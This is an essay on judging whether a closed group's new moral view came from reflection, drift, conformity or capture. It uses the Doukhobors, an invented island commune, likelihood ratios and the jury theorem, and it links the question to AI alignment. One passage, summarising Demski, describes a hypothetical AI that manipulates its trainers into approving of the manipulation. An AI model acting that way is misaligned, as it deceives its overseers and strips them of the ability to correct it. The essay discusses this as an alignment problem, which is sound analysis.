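# Telling moral reflection from drift or capture in closed groups

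## What is the problem with judging a closed group from outside?

A closed group is one whose members argue mostly with one another and whose reasoning outsiders cannot fully follow or check. Religious settlements, revolutionary cells and some research communities fit this description to different degrees. Such groups sometimes come to hold moral views that the people around them find strange. An outsider, meaning anyone who must judge the new view without having the reasons for it, has to decide whether the members have seen something everyone else missed, talked themselves into an error, or been led to the view by someone who wanted them to hold it. This question has recently become practical in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on acceptable values, because some proposals would leave the choice of values to simulated people who reflect in isolation.

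The Doukhobors, a Christian sect of Russian peasants who rejected priests, icons and church ritual, show how hard it can be to judge a closed group from outside. In the 1840s Tsar Nicholas I moved them from what is now Ukraine to the Caucasus, where they lived, prayed and quarrelled in their own villages for the next fifty years. In 1895 several thousand of them burned the guns they had kept for protection, and their young men refused to serve in the army. They believed that God lives in every person and that killing is therefore always wrong. Officials of an empire that relied on conscription found this absurd and seditious. The state punished the objectors severely and exiled many of them to Yakutia, in Siberia.

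The Doukhobors may have reasoned their way to pacifism, or they may have adopted it because a leader told them to. Long before they burned their weapons, they believed that God lives in everyone, and pacifism follows fairly directly from that belief. But a disputed succession had split the community in 1887, and the call to burn the weapons came from Peter Verigin, who led one side and sent his instructions from exile. The same instructions told his followers to give up meat, alcohol and tobacco. A reader who admires pacifism will be inclined to say that the Doukhobors reasoned well, and a reader who thinks it dangerous will suspect Verigin, but both are judging only by the conclusion.

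### Five causes, one visible result

In moral reflection, people change their moral view because they have considered reasons, evidence and experience. One method, which the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, is to revise judgements about cases and general principles against each other until the two fit. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, presents the method as an answer to the worry that unexamined judgements are shaped by accidents of a person's history. Some of what changes a reflective group's view may be hard to explain to outsiders. Hermann, in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, argues that people work out what justice means partly by trying out laws and institutions, so that beliefs and practices change together. People in a village that has lived without weapons for ten years may have learned something about living that way that they cannot put into writing.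 They end up confident and in agreement because they have considered the same arguments and shared those ten years.

Drift can bring a group to agree on a view by chance. Suppose that in a community of fifty, each member of a new generation adopts the view of one elder picked at random. Some views die out by chance, and in a closed group nothing brings them back. Eventually only one is left. A view that five of the original fifty held has a one in ten chance of surviving, whatever its merits. Children who grow up with the surviving view have never met anyone who believes otherwise, so they are confident in it too.

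Conformity produces agreement faster than reflection does. People adopt a view, or profess it, because others hold it or punish those who reject it. Doubters go quiet, and the most stubborn leave. Anyone who looks around then sees only agreement and takes it as a reason to accept the view.

In capture, a person, a faction or a process steers the group's views for ends that the group did not choose. A leader can do this by deciding who may speak and what members may read, even while every member stays sincere. Capture may not even require anyone to plan it. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, a January 2024 essay by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a "trap" as a value system that is both viral and bad. A value system is viral if merely considering it gives a person a better than even chance of adopting it permanently. It is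 bad if it is at most one hundredth as good as what the person would have reached through perfect reflection.

Degeneration is a group's gradual loss of the ability to notice and correct its own errors. Critics die or leave, nobody trains new ones, and views that would once have drawn objections go unchallenged. Degeneration explains why a mistake survives more than where it came from, so it usually works together with one of the other causes.

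Real cases mix these causes. Even in a community that reasons very well, most members take most of their views on trust, and a view that began in honest argument can persist because of fear. The outsider wants to know which cause explains the change and its direction.

The question of whether a group is right still arises for readers who doubt that there are moral truths. *On the limits of idealized values* describes idealizing subjectivism, on which a thing is valuable for a person because that person would value it after ideal reflection, with full information and a clear head. For someone who holds this position, the group is right if it has reached a view that the outsider would also come to accept under those conditions. (There may be no single such view if the order in which people meet the arguments affects their conclusions.) The book *Moral Teleology* defends moral progress but denies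 that moral realism, the belief in mind-independent moral facts, can account for it. On any of these accounts, it matters whether the group reached its view by weighing reasons or through the influence of Verigin's letters.

### Why the easy answers fail

Outsiders naturally start with a content test, judging a group's change of view by whether the conclusion seems right to them. The problem is that their own morality is probably wrong somewhere. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, points out that nearly every past society had grave moral blind spots while thinking well of itself. The Romans took pride in having abolished human sacrifice but continued to crucify people and keep slaves. A Roman who applied a content test to a sect that condemned slavery would have rejected its view. Many American colonists made the same judgement of the Quakers who turned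 against slaveholding in the eighteenth century.

Williams imagines someone who considers fifteen independent practices and is 95% sure of each that it is not a moral catastrophe. That person should be only about 46% sure that none of them is, since 0.95 to the fifteenth power is roughly 0.46. The figure is higher if moral errors tend to occur together, but a longer list would lower it, and Williams thinks a full list would have well over fifteen practices. Either way, a content test rejects a group's moral views where they have improved on the judge's.

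The content of a group's new moral view is still some evidence of whether the group has gone wrong. If a community came to believe it should starve its left-handed children, outsiders could tell that it had gone wrong without studying its procedures. Philosophers disagree about how far outsiders can be this confident about other views. Sarah McGrath has argued that on controversial moral questions, people have no reason to think they are less likely to be wrong than those who disagree with them. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* replies that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reject her claim on those two issues. Even if the reply is correct, it concerns questions that people have argued over in public for decades, while outsiders have often barely considered a closed group's new view.

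The opposite policy is to defer to the members, since they have thought about the matter for years and the outsider has not. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi 2018) describes deferring as relying on an expert's competence instead of fully evaluating the evidence oneself. That is reasonable when there are grounds for believing in the competence, as with a weather forecaster whose record anyone can compare with the weather. Moral advice has no such plain check. Some philosophers suggest looking at how the lives of those who follow it turn out. This may work for advice about marriages and friendships, but the fact that the Doukhobors who followed their new view ended up in Siberia hardly settles whether they were right.

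An outsider who defers to a closed group without grounds for trusting it will accept whatever a manipulator can get the group to believe. Such deference also gives manipulators a reason to try, since whoever controls the group then controls everyone who defers to it. Adopting a position between one's own view and the group's does not solve the problem, because how far to move depends on how reliable the group is, which the outsider does not know.

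Often the best course is for the outsider to ask for the group's arguments and think them through, but by hypothesis the outsider cannot follow all of them. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats* adds that people who want good values have something like a duty to listen to new ones, or they will settle too early, but that if traps exist, listening is how people fall into them. Good ideas are likely to be viral too, because it is generally easier to convince people of true things than of false ones. So the outsider would have to tell good viral ideas from bad ones without properly considering either.

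The members will usually report, sincerely, that they have made progress. Their report is poor evidence, because people can get a feeling of insight from one thing and mistake it for insight into another. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, showed 3,000 Americans claims about the world that nobody can prove or refute. For some participants the last word was scrambled, as in "Free will is a powerful oinliusl", and they had fifteen seconds to solve it before they rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). Solving the anagram gave them no evidence about the claim, yet in the first half of the sample, claims averaged 7.21 when the puzzle had given the participant an "aha" moment and 6.35 when it had not. The second half gave nearly the same result.

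This effect is small and brief. In a second experiment, with 1,564 people, a ten-second pause between puzzle and claim lowered the average rating from 6.94 to 5.98, about the same as for people who rated the claims before doing any puzzle. Convictions that last for decades need some other explanation. The feeling also carries some information, since participants solved more of the anagrams that gave them an "aha", and *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports that false insights feel weaker than true ones. But an experimenter can check the feeling against an anagram's answer. In a moral community, members who have reasoned well and members who have been won over by a gifted leader both feel that they understand more than before, and an outsider hears the same testimony from each.

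All these difficulties are at their worst in an emulated deliberation, in which simulated humans reflect, perhaps for centuries of their own time, and an AI then acts on their conclusions. Paul Christiano proposed a version of this in 2012. It is a form of indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as a family of approaches that specify an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Outsiders could learn about the Doukhobors from neighbours, tax collectors and deserters. The simulated people would have no neighbours, whoever ran the simulation could control everything they read, and their reasoning might be too long for anyone outside to follow. Their conclusions would also matter more, because a powerful AI would put them into effect, whereas Russians in 1895 could ignore the Doukhobors' opinion of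 war.

### What counts as a mark

If neither the conclusion nor the members' confidence will do, the outsider is left with a process test, which judges a change of view by how it came about, whatever the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about which processes make a change legitimate. There is a practical obstacle too, since the outsider did not see the process and has only its traces. A trace is useful if it is more likely to appear after reflection than after drift, conformity or capture. Call such a trace a mark. Its strength is a likelihood ratio:

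likelihood ratio = P(observation, given reflection) ÷ P(observation, given the rival cause)

The outsider multiplies the initial odds that the group reflected by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose an outsider initially thinks capture is four times as likely as reflection, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 80% of reflective groups and 40% of captured groups show a certain mark. The ratio is 2, so seeing the mark changes the odds to 1 to 2. Of 100 such groups, 20 reflected and 80 were captured. The mark appears in 16 of the 20 and 32 of the 80, so among the groups that show it, captured ones still outnumber reflective ones by two to one. The probability of reflection has risen from 20% to 33%. If the mark is missing, the odds fall to 4 to 48, or 1 to 12.

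Even if most reflective groups show the mark, we can't conclude that a group showing it has reflected, because captured groups may show it just as often. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected to a similar mistake in the case of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman whom a jury had convicted of murdering her two infants. An expert witness had testified that two natural cot deaths in a family like hers would occur once in 73 million cases, and some newspapers took this as the chance that she was innocent. But double murder is also very rare, and the letter explained that the likelihood of the deaths under one explanation must be compared with their likelihood under the other. By this standard, the members' sense of progress is almost worthless as evidence, because nearly all reflective groups and nearly all captured ones have it, so the ratio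 of the two likelihoods is near 1.

A likelihood ratio compares reflection with one particular rival. Suppose an outsider gives reflection a probability of 20% and conformity and capture 40% each, and then learns that members repeat the new view in private, where nobody can punish them. Suppose also that 80% of reflective groups would pass this check, along with 10% of conforming groups and 80% of captured groups, whose members believe what they say. Passing favours reflection over conformity by eight to one, but does not favour it over capture. The probability of reflection rises only to 31%, because most of the probability that conformity loses goes to capture.

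Nobody has counted reflective and captured communities, so percentages like these are illustrations, and an outsider may know only that a ratio is somewhat above 1. The ratios can also change, though more slowly for marks that are hard to fake. A leader who learns that outsiders look for a certain mark will try to supply it, and if 80% of captured groups come to show a mark that 40% showed before, it has become useless.

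Several weak marks can combine into stronger evidence. If two marks each have a ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds. But this is valid only if, within each kind of group, a group that shows one mark is no more likely to show the other. The witness in the Clark case broke this rule when he squared the estimated frequency of a single cot death, about 1 in 8,500, to get his figure of 1 in 73 million. The Royal Statistical Society noted that unknown genetic or environmental factors may run in a family, which would make a second death much more likely after a first.

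In closed groups, too, two marks of reflection can have a common cause. A leader who cares about the community's reputation, for example, may both publish its minutes and welcome visitors. If the second mark always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds of reflection stay at 1 to 2. The marks may also be only partly linked. Suppose that among groups showing the first mark, 85% of the reflective ones and 70% of the captured ones also show the second. Both marks then appear in 68% of all reflective groups and 28% of all captured ones. Together they are about 2.4 times as common in reflective groups, instead of 4 times, so the probability of reflection is 38% rather than the 50% that simple multiplication gave.

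The letter also warns that the same data were used both to choose the characteristics that defined "a family like hers" and to estimate how rare cot death was in such families, which can bias the result. An outsider does something similar by choosing the marks after getting to know the group. Admirers of the Doukhobors could pick their endurance under persecution and critics their obedience to Verigin, so that each side's marks supported its own verdict. To learn anything from marks, an outsider has to choose them, and set rough ratios for them, before looking at the group.

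## What makes a change of moral view legitimate?

To use a process test, an outsider needs some idea of which processes are good. Philosophers and AI researchers have given at least six answers, most of which depend on facts that are hard to see from outside the group. An invented case makes them easier to compare.

Sixty people live on an island farm. When they settled there, they thought, like nearly everyone, that parents should put their own children first. Ten years later they all believe this is favouritism, no better than a judge ruling for a cousin. They raise the children in common and leave their savings to a shared fund. Ruth, who wanted control of the money from the start, runs the library, leads the evening discussions and manages the fund. She stocked books that argue against family loyalty and left out the best replies. She also privately told each person who was unsure that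 the others already agreed, when most did not. Nobody else knows this. The members are sincere, and any of them could leave tomorrow. A visitor can't dismiss their view as absurd, since Plato wanted the guardians of his ideal city to hold their children in common.

### Control over the change

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the main question is how far people direct the change in their own values. She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through parts of a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. The outcome is the same, so whatever is wrong with Elsa's change must lie in how it happened. Daniel could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at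 any point. The cult's methods took most of that freedom from Elsa, even if she chose her first meetings with the group.

Ammann finds a third case unclear. Finley has no view about jazz, then becomes obsessed with it after a recommendation algorithm supplies weeks of jazz videos. As far as a visitor can tell, the islanders resemble Finley more than Elsa. Nobody drugs or threatens them, but someone else chose what they read.

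The visitor could check whether boats run and whether members may break off a discussion. But whether members are free to stop depends on what would happen if they tried, and people seldom want to try when someone else is shaping their opinions. Their freedom would be easier to see if they had once halted or reversed the change against Ruth's wishes. The test is also of little use for children born on the island, who never had an earlier view from which to direct the change. Ammann calls her account provisional and wants to examine it against parenting and education.

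One reader objected that a change can be acceptable even if nobody could have steered it, just as crossing a hanging bridge may be a good idea even though stopping halfway is dangerous. The reader would accept a change if the person approves of it now and would also approve under coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Ammann found this appealing but doubted that each person has a single idealized self or that anyone could find out what it would accept. She would rather miss some good changes than drop the steering requirement, and would not press a button that made everyone peaceful. A group can therefore fail her test even if its new view is better.

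### Endorsement and later approval

Abram Demski, who also works on alignment, begins with one person's trust in another's judgement. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a claim x if she expects that she would adopt it on learning what it is:

P_Alice(x | P_Bob(x) = p) = p

For example, if Alice endorses Bob on the weather and learned that he gives rain a 70% chance, she would give it 70% too. She need not know how he reached his figure, and she need not endorse him on medicine. An outsider who defers to a closed group is in Alice's position. The formula defines deference but gives the outsider no reason to defer.

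People sometimes endorse the wrong things, so Demski uses "legitimacy" for the ideal they should endorse. The difference between what people endorse and what they should endorse matters most when someone is trying to win endorsement. A machine that searched for whatever people would endorse most strongly would probably find something that exploits a flaw in their judgment. Ruth did a crude version of this search when she tried books and private conversations until the doubters gave way, and she could have done the same for a worse view.

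The islanders' current approval of the change is weak evidence that it was legitimate, for a related reason. A change in people's values also changes the standard by which they judge it, so they will probably approve however it came about. Demski describes an AI that fully trusts its future beliefs. If it foresees that its trainers will tell it tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it shuts down today, which looks obedient. But if it can manipulate the trainers into approving of the manipulation, it may treat that future approval as a reason to go ahead. To avoid this, the AI would have to discount beliefs it reached through manipulated feedback, so it would need a way to recognise manipulation that doesn't depend on whether people approve afterwards.

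Members' later regret is stronger evidence that a change of moral view came from capture than their continued approval is that it came from reflection. Suppose many members later turn against the change in 5% of reflective groups and 20% of captured ones. If this happens, the odds of capture against reflection are multiplied by four. If it doesn't, the odds of reflection against capture are multiplied by only 95/80, or about 1.2, and even that overstates the evidence if the people who regretted the change have moved away. A better test would use what members thought at the start. If they had written down in the first year how they meant to settle disagreements, a visitor could check whether later discussions followed those rules, without relying on anyone whose values have since changed.

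Demski also lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy. An outsider who cannot follow the argument cannot check some of them, such as whether each step is valid or whether the reasoners were aiming at a fixed conclusion. But the outsider may be able to learn whether people had a chance to object, whether separate lines of argument led to the same conclusion, and whether the group's way of reasoning has worked on other questions. These signs can still mislead. The islanders had a chance to object every evening, but few did, because each doubter believed the rest had already agreed.

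The list is incomplete, but Demski hopes it doesn't need to be complete. A reasoner that is already roughly legitimate might notice and correct its remaining faults, as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. This is a "basin of attraction" argument. Demski concedes that missing even some methods of manipulation could be catastrophic. In the comments, one reader objected that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that acting on them could lead to incompatible results, so there may be no single endpoint. Another expected a basin to exist but thought it important to understand it before relying on it.

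The island shows how self-correction can fail. Members correct one another in the evening discussions, which Ruth leads. They may well catch mistakes about crops and schooling there, but they are unlikely to catch the mistakes Ruth depends on.

### Approval under ideal conditions

Approval under ideal conditions, the standard used in idealizing subjectivism, may be a better guide than actual approval, which is so easy to produce. But Joe Carlsmith, in his essay on idealized values, finds it hard to say which conditions are ideal. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would be glad afterwards, while an altruist who has only heard of it is horrified, so it is unclear whether ideal reflection should include reading it.

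People's present preferences are an unreliable test of whether a change of moral view is legitimate, because people are often torn about how they want to reflect, and some would lock in their current beliefs before learning much. Using their idealized preferences instead is circular, since those preferences depend on the choice of ideal. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting procedure by a vote held under the best voting procedure. A person's approval after the change is also too easy to produce. Someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also get them to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

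Even a fixed procedure might not always lead to the same answer. An islander who read the missing replies before Ruth's books might keep the old view, while one who read Ruth's books first might give it up, even though both eventually read everything. Experiments can test how often groups show this path dependence. More reflection may not remove it, and it is unclear how much would be enough, since even if ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years, one could still ask what a hundred copies would conclude after a billion.

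Carlsmith thinks a person can be morally mistaken. For example, torturing cats is a mistake for someone if no plausible way of idealizing that person would lead to it. This helps an outsider judge extreme views, but the islanders' view of the family is not extreme.

Carlsmith discusses another criterion that might be more useful to an outsider, which is that persuasion is more suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. Ruth's lie that everyone else already agreed could have persuaded the islanders of almost anything. A visitor might therefore ask whether the same methods have led the group to several unrelated views. In his letters, for example, Verigin told his followers both to burn their weapons and to give up tobacco. This evidence is limited, because people also grow attached to whichever home town they are raised in, and few would call that manipulation. The test can also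 miss manipulation that works only because of its particular message.

Nobody can observe the islanders' ideal selves. Emulated deliberation would try to simulate their reflection instead of imagining it, but somebody would still have to choose among the possible simulations.

### Explaining the old mistake

The philosophers Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre compare only the old view and the new one, without appealing to ideal conditions. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor argues that people can sometimes show one view to be better than another without a neutral standard for measuring both. They do this by showing that moving from the old view to the new one was a gain, and that nobody could plausibly describe the reverse move as a gain.

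His main example comes from physics. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the gun. Renaissance philosophers in Padua looked in vain for whatever was pushing it. Galileo and his successors decided that continued motion needs no explanation. Their theory deals with the cannonball and also explains why the Aristotelians kept running into trouble, while the Aristotelians had no comparable account of Galileo.

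MacIntyre (2012), in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, an essay first published in 1977, begins with crises in ordinary life. One example is a man who believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly until they suddenly fire him. Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* that the crisis ends when the man, besides correcting his opinion of them, has a new story that shows both how he could sensibly have believed what he did and how that belief misled him so badly. MacIntyre later held that people and traditions in this position must solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why their earlier view was open to that failure, and fit the solution and the explanation into their longer history.

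A visitor could apply this test without taking sides about the family, by asking the islanders why they used to think otherwise. They would say that they had mistaken possessiveness for love, and that this was why their old families quarrelled over wills. But a captured group can usually tell such a story too. Anyone can explain a former belief by saying they were selfish or blind, and that explanation fits every belief equally well.

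Taylor's example suggests a stricter version of the test. The Aristotelians knew they had a problem with projectiles before Galileo solved it. So the visitor could look for complaints the islanders recorded before their views changed, and check whether the new view deals with those complaints. If islanders complained in letters from the first year that parents were giving their own children the easiest work, and the new arrangement ended this, that is some evidence of reflection. If nobody mentioned the problem until Ruth's books arrived, the islanders may have got both the problem and the solution from the books. The evidence is modest, because a clever manipulator would build on existing complaints.

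The test also requires the visitor to explain the change from the point of view of someone who still believes in putting one's own children first. This is easy for someone who knows about Ruth's lies, but a visitor who has never heard of them can't explain why sixty people stopped believing it, and will think better of the change than it deserves.

Taylor thinks some changes justify themselves more directly. In his example, Joe was unsure whether he loved Anne, because he also resented her and vaguely assumed that love and resentment exclude each other. Once he sees that they don't, he is sure that he loves her, and he trusts his new opinion because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. An outsider can't rely much on Joe's certainty, because his feeling of insight may be misplaced, as in the anagram experiments, and someone could have talked him into his new opinion.

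Both philosophers claim only that the later view is better than the earlier one. Taylor accepts that reasoning may be unable to settle disagreements between people from very different cultures, though he warns against giving up on it too early. A relativist would add that each side may sincerely find its own account more convincing.

### Beliefs that survive their own history

Bernard Williams (not the Williams who wrote about moral catastrophe) proposed a test for beliefs that support some people's power over others, which asks whether the people who hold such a belief would keep it if they understood how they came to hold it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, discusses the principle behind the test, which is that coercive power should not itself create people's acceptance of its justification. If a king's schools teach that the king rules by right, the pupils'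 belief is no evidence that he does. Ruth coerces nobody, so the principle does not strictly cover her. But she used her position to produce the islanders' belief, which keeps money flowing into a fund she controls.

This test is the closest of them to an experiment someone could carry out. A visitor who discovered Ruth's lies could tell the members about them, supply the missing books and come back in a year. If the members no longer held the belief, it had probably depended on the deception. If they still held it, they might have found good reasons for it, or they might have been unable to face being wrong after signing away their children's inheritance.

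The visitor has to know the history first, and visitors to a closed group often don't. The members might also take the disclosure for slander. In a weaker version of the test, the visitor can ask, without knowing any secrets, whether members are free to study how their view arose by reading the old minutes and talking to people who left. A group that forbids this gives outsiders some reason to think its view would not survive the inquiry.

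A belief with an accidental history can still be legitimate. Most people who believe men and women are equals would probably have believed otherwise if they had lived in the twelfth century, and knowing this does not make them give up the belief. It is more troubling to learn that someone who profits from a belief planted it.

### Good procedures and good histories

Some philosophers consider whether moral progress might consist entirely in following a good procedure. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines this idea, which adapts a distinction from Rawls. A criminal trial can follow every rule and still reach the wrong verdict, whereas a fair lottery has no correct winner apart from the one it produces. A pure proceduralist thinks moral progress is like the lottery, in that a change counts as progress because the right procedure produced it.

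The paper's test case is a procedure proposed by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a conversation in which everyone affected takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. The islanders' discussions fell short because members lacked important information and the children, whose lives changed most, had no say. A visitor could learn something about participation and access to information from the attendance records and the library shelves, but could hardly measure sympathy.

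Yet a pure proceduralist cannot reject the view indefinitely because of its origin. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that a bad origin does not by itself discredit a belief, since people might have reached the same belief in better circumstances. If the islanders learned everything, met again on fair terms and kept their view, the proceduralist would have no remaining objection.

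A harder problem arises when nobody asks for a new discussion. Kitcher uses the term "false consciousness" for cases where a community denies some members a way of life that would suit them, and at least some of those members accept the denial. His example is women who accepted the limits patriarchal societies set for them. He wants societies to review such limits from time to time, even if nobody objects. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* replies that a pure proceduralist has no reason to demand this, because on that theory there is no problem until somebody raises one. Anyone who says the islanders ought to reopen the question relies on a standard from outside the procedure.

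Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, turns from ideal conversations to real history. He wants a vindicating genealogy, a history of a belief that gives people more confidence in it. To avoid circularity, he says the historian may not call a development progress merely because it led to the belief. People who do not hold the belief should be able to recognise the signs of progress too, just as someone can see that people live longer than they used to without accepting modern medical theory.

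Smyth tests this on the belief that people should be free from domination. In his sketch, three developments from the sixteenth century onwards prepared Western countries for it. People paid more attention to their inner lives, gained wealth and knowledge, and found it easier to travel and organise. Severe oppression then provoked them into demanding protection. The older belief, that some people are naturally inferior and belong at the bottom, flourished where most people were poor, isolated and unable to express themselves. Smyth finds it strange that a true belief should need such conditions, since mathematics, he points out, does not advance when people are hungry and cut off from one another.

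An outsider can ask of any closed group whether its new view depends on members being unable to read, talk or travel freely. On the island it did. If the waverers had compared views, they would have found that most people had not yet agreed to anything. The visitor could at least see that the library was one-sided. Isolation alone should count as weaker evidence of capture, because people may also withdraw from the world to think. Reflection need not be calm, either. In Smyth's history, fear and anger drove the people who demanded emancipation, and many were defending their own interests.

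### Where the content test comes back in

Most of these proposals depend partly on a judgement about which conclusions are good, even though they look like tests of process. Taylor gives the example of Pete, who behaved badly at home because he half-consciously believed that his family owed him more as the eldest child. Pete gives up the belief, and Taylor describes this as clearing up a confusion. In a society where eldest sons inherit the land, the neighbours might say that Pete was right before and is confused now. Anyone who decides between these two descriptions is relying on a view about what families owe their children.

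Similarly, Ammann's Daniel begins with an inkling that jazz is worth loving, and Ammann follows the philosopher Agnes Callard in treating such an inkling as a partial grasp of something good. If Daniel had patiently taught himself to love dogfighting, he would have been just as free, but fewer readers would find the change unproblematic. Ammann could answer that this change was legitimate but bad. But then knowing that a change was legitimate gives an outsider little reason to trust the result.

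Carlsmith notes that people who include empathy or calm in their idea of ideal reflection are already expressing a preference, since the facts alone do not show that calm judgment is a better guide than heated judgment. Demski lists widely shared assumptions as a point in an argument's favour, which puts any group that has moved away from common opinion at a disadvantage.

Kitcher requires the participants in his conversation to treat one another as equals, which a believer in natural hierarchy would reject. He also derives the right procedure from the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights, where he is already confident of the right answer. This is a content test, but a defensible one, just as it is reasonable to check a thermometer in ice and boiling water before using it to measure an unknown temperature. A procedure that suited those campaigns may not, however, suit a different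 kind of question.

Smyth takes the most care to avoid circularity, but he still has to decide which human capacities matter. A defender of hierarchy could say that reverence and obedience are ordinary capacities too, and that emancipated societies stunt them. Bernard Williams's test depends least on the outsider's own morality, because the members judge by their own standards whether the history of their belief discredits it. But on the island, Ruth has had ten years to shape those standards.

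## When is agreement inside a group evidence that it is right?

All sixty people on the island farm now agree about the family, and a visitor may think that sixty people are less likely to be wrong than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when this is true. His jury theorem applies to a question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose the members of a group judge independently, and each has the same chance, above one half, of answering correctly. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

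Even mediocre judges do well together. If 101 people are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), for k = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. Each person is wrong 40% of the time, but the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time.

If each member is right with probability 0.4 instead, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. This matters for moral questions, where a whole society can share a blind spot. If the average Roman was more likely than not to be wrong about slavery, asking more Romans would have made the majority more likely to be wrong.

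### Copying and unanimity

Suppose now that the 101 members judge independently half the time and all copy one leader the rest of the time. The leader is no more accurate than the others. Their majority is right with probability 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.79. Fifteen people who always judged independently would do about as well. Recruiting more members barely helps, since a group that copies this often is right at most 80% of the time.

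In this example, a divided vote is much better evidence than a unanimous one, because an outsider can tell from the vote whether the members copied the leader. Members who judge independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, typically split about 61 to 40. The chance that all 101 independently give the right answer is 0.6^101, or about one in 25 billion trillion, and the chance that they all give the wrong one is smaller still. An outsider who sees a unanimous vote can therefore be practically certain that everyone copied the leader, and the view has only the leader's 60% chance of being right. A 61 to 40 vote shows that they did not copy. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, that vote makes the majority's answer about 5,000 times as likely to be right as wrong (1.5 to the power of 21, the majority's lead in votes).

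Better judges would still rarely be unanimous. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Miller imagines 100 people who each independently have a 95% chance of believing a claim. All 100 will believe it only about 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will believe it about 99% of the time. An outsider should therefore expect a few dissenters in a large group of competent people who think for themselves.

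Strong evidence can make a group unanimous without any copying. If 101 people are standing in the rain, they will all say that it is raining. When each member is independently right with probability 0.999, all 101 are right about 90% of the time. An outsider therefore has to ask how easy the question is. People have argued about family loyalty since Plato without settling it, so sixty independent verdicts on the same side would be surprising unless the islanders have evidence that other people lack, which they may after ten years of raising children in common.

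But shared evidence can mislead everyone at once, and on the island Ruth chose much of that evidence. Suppose what the members have read and lived through points to the right answer 90% of the time, and nearly everyone follows it. Then the group is right about 90% of the time, and so is any one member. An outsider can learn which way the evidence points by counting how many members hold each view, but the 10% chance that the evidence is misleading remains.

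Members who have discussed a question for years may also agree because they have heard one another's reasons, so early votes are more informative than late ones. If the islanders were unanimous on the first evening about a question that divides people everywhere else, they probably did not judge independently. If their minutes record a 35 to 25 vote that became 50 to 10 over several years and then unanimous, they may have persuaded one another, though the doubters may also have tired of arguing.

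### Leaders, followers and track records

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject can choose between two supposed experts who disagree. An outsider who hears conflicting accounts from a closed group and a former member is in much the same position. Goldman considers five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, assessments of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

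The novice can learn something from a debate between experts without being able to check their premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman takes this as a fallible sign that the first knows more. He gives little weight to quick, smooth replies, since lawyers can coach a witness to give them. A visitor to the island could put a former member's objections to the islanders and see whether they have answers. But a group that has defended its doctrine for years will be fluent, and the visitor lacks some of the knowledge needed to tell an answer from a fluent evasion.

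Credentials are even less useful here. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have learned what the examiners consider fundamental. If Ruth certifies the island's teachers, their certificates show mainly that they agree with her.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but a gap that wide is a reason to check who funded a study. On the island, a visitor can find out that the person who leads the discussions also manages the savings, even without knowing about her lies.

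Goldman's treatment of numbers bears most directly on closed groups. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. To work out what a follower's agreement is worth, he uses the likelihood ratio, the same measure that gives the strength of a mark. Let H be the claim, X the leader and Y a follower. When both believe H, the ratio is:

[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

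The left-hand bracket gives the evidence from the leader's belief, and the right-hand bracket gives what the follower adds. For a blind follower, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the follower adds nothing. A follower who agrees with the leader 80% of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong, also adds nothing. Agreement supports the leader's claim only if the follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. For example, agreement from someone who accepts 90% of the leader's true claims and 45% of the false ones doubles the odds that the claim is true.

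A member can therefore add evidence without having reached the view alone. Goldman allows for someone who hears the leader's reasons, thinks of objections the leader never considered, and accepts the view only after answering them. An islander who got the idea from one of Ruth's books could still be a partly independent witness if good objections would have led the islander to reject it.

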